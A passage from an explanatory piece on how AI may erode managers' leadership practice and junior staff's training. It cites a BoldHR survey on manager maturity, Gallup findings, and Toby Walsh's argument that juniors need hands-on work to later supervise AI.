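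Managers who keep their jobs may also get less practice at leading. Human Resources Director's *AI is quietly killing the job that made you a leader* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,627 people by the Australian firm BoldHR, which sorted managers into levels of maturity. It placed 47% of middle managers at the "order-taker" level, and the share at the top level hadn't grown since 2024. BoldHR's founder, Rebecca Houghton, says managers under pressure to be productive are going back to the operational work they used to do. She thinks their jobs are more likely to be downgraded than lost to AI. The levels are debatable, since BoldHR designed the scale and works with the companies it measures. But the return to hands-on work fits Gallup's finding that managers spend much of their week on it.

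Some companies, such as Block with its player-coaches, want managers who still do hands-on work, and a manager who writes code may be a better judge of programmers. It is unclear whether such managers also learn to settle disputes, allocate money and answer for other people's mistakes, which they will need to do if they become executives.

AI may take away the earlier stage of training as well. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, points out that lawyers need to have drafted contracts themselves before they can check the ones an AI drafts. He suggests that some businesses may have to pay junior staff to do work that AI could do more efficiently, so that they learn enough to supervise the AI later.
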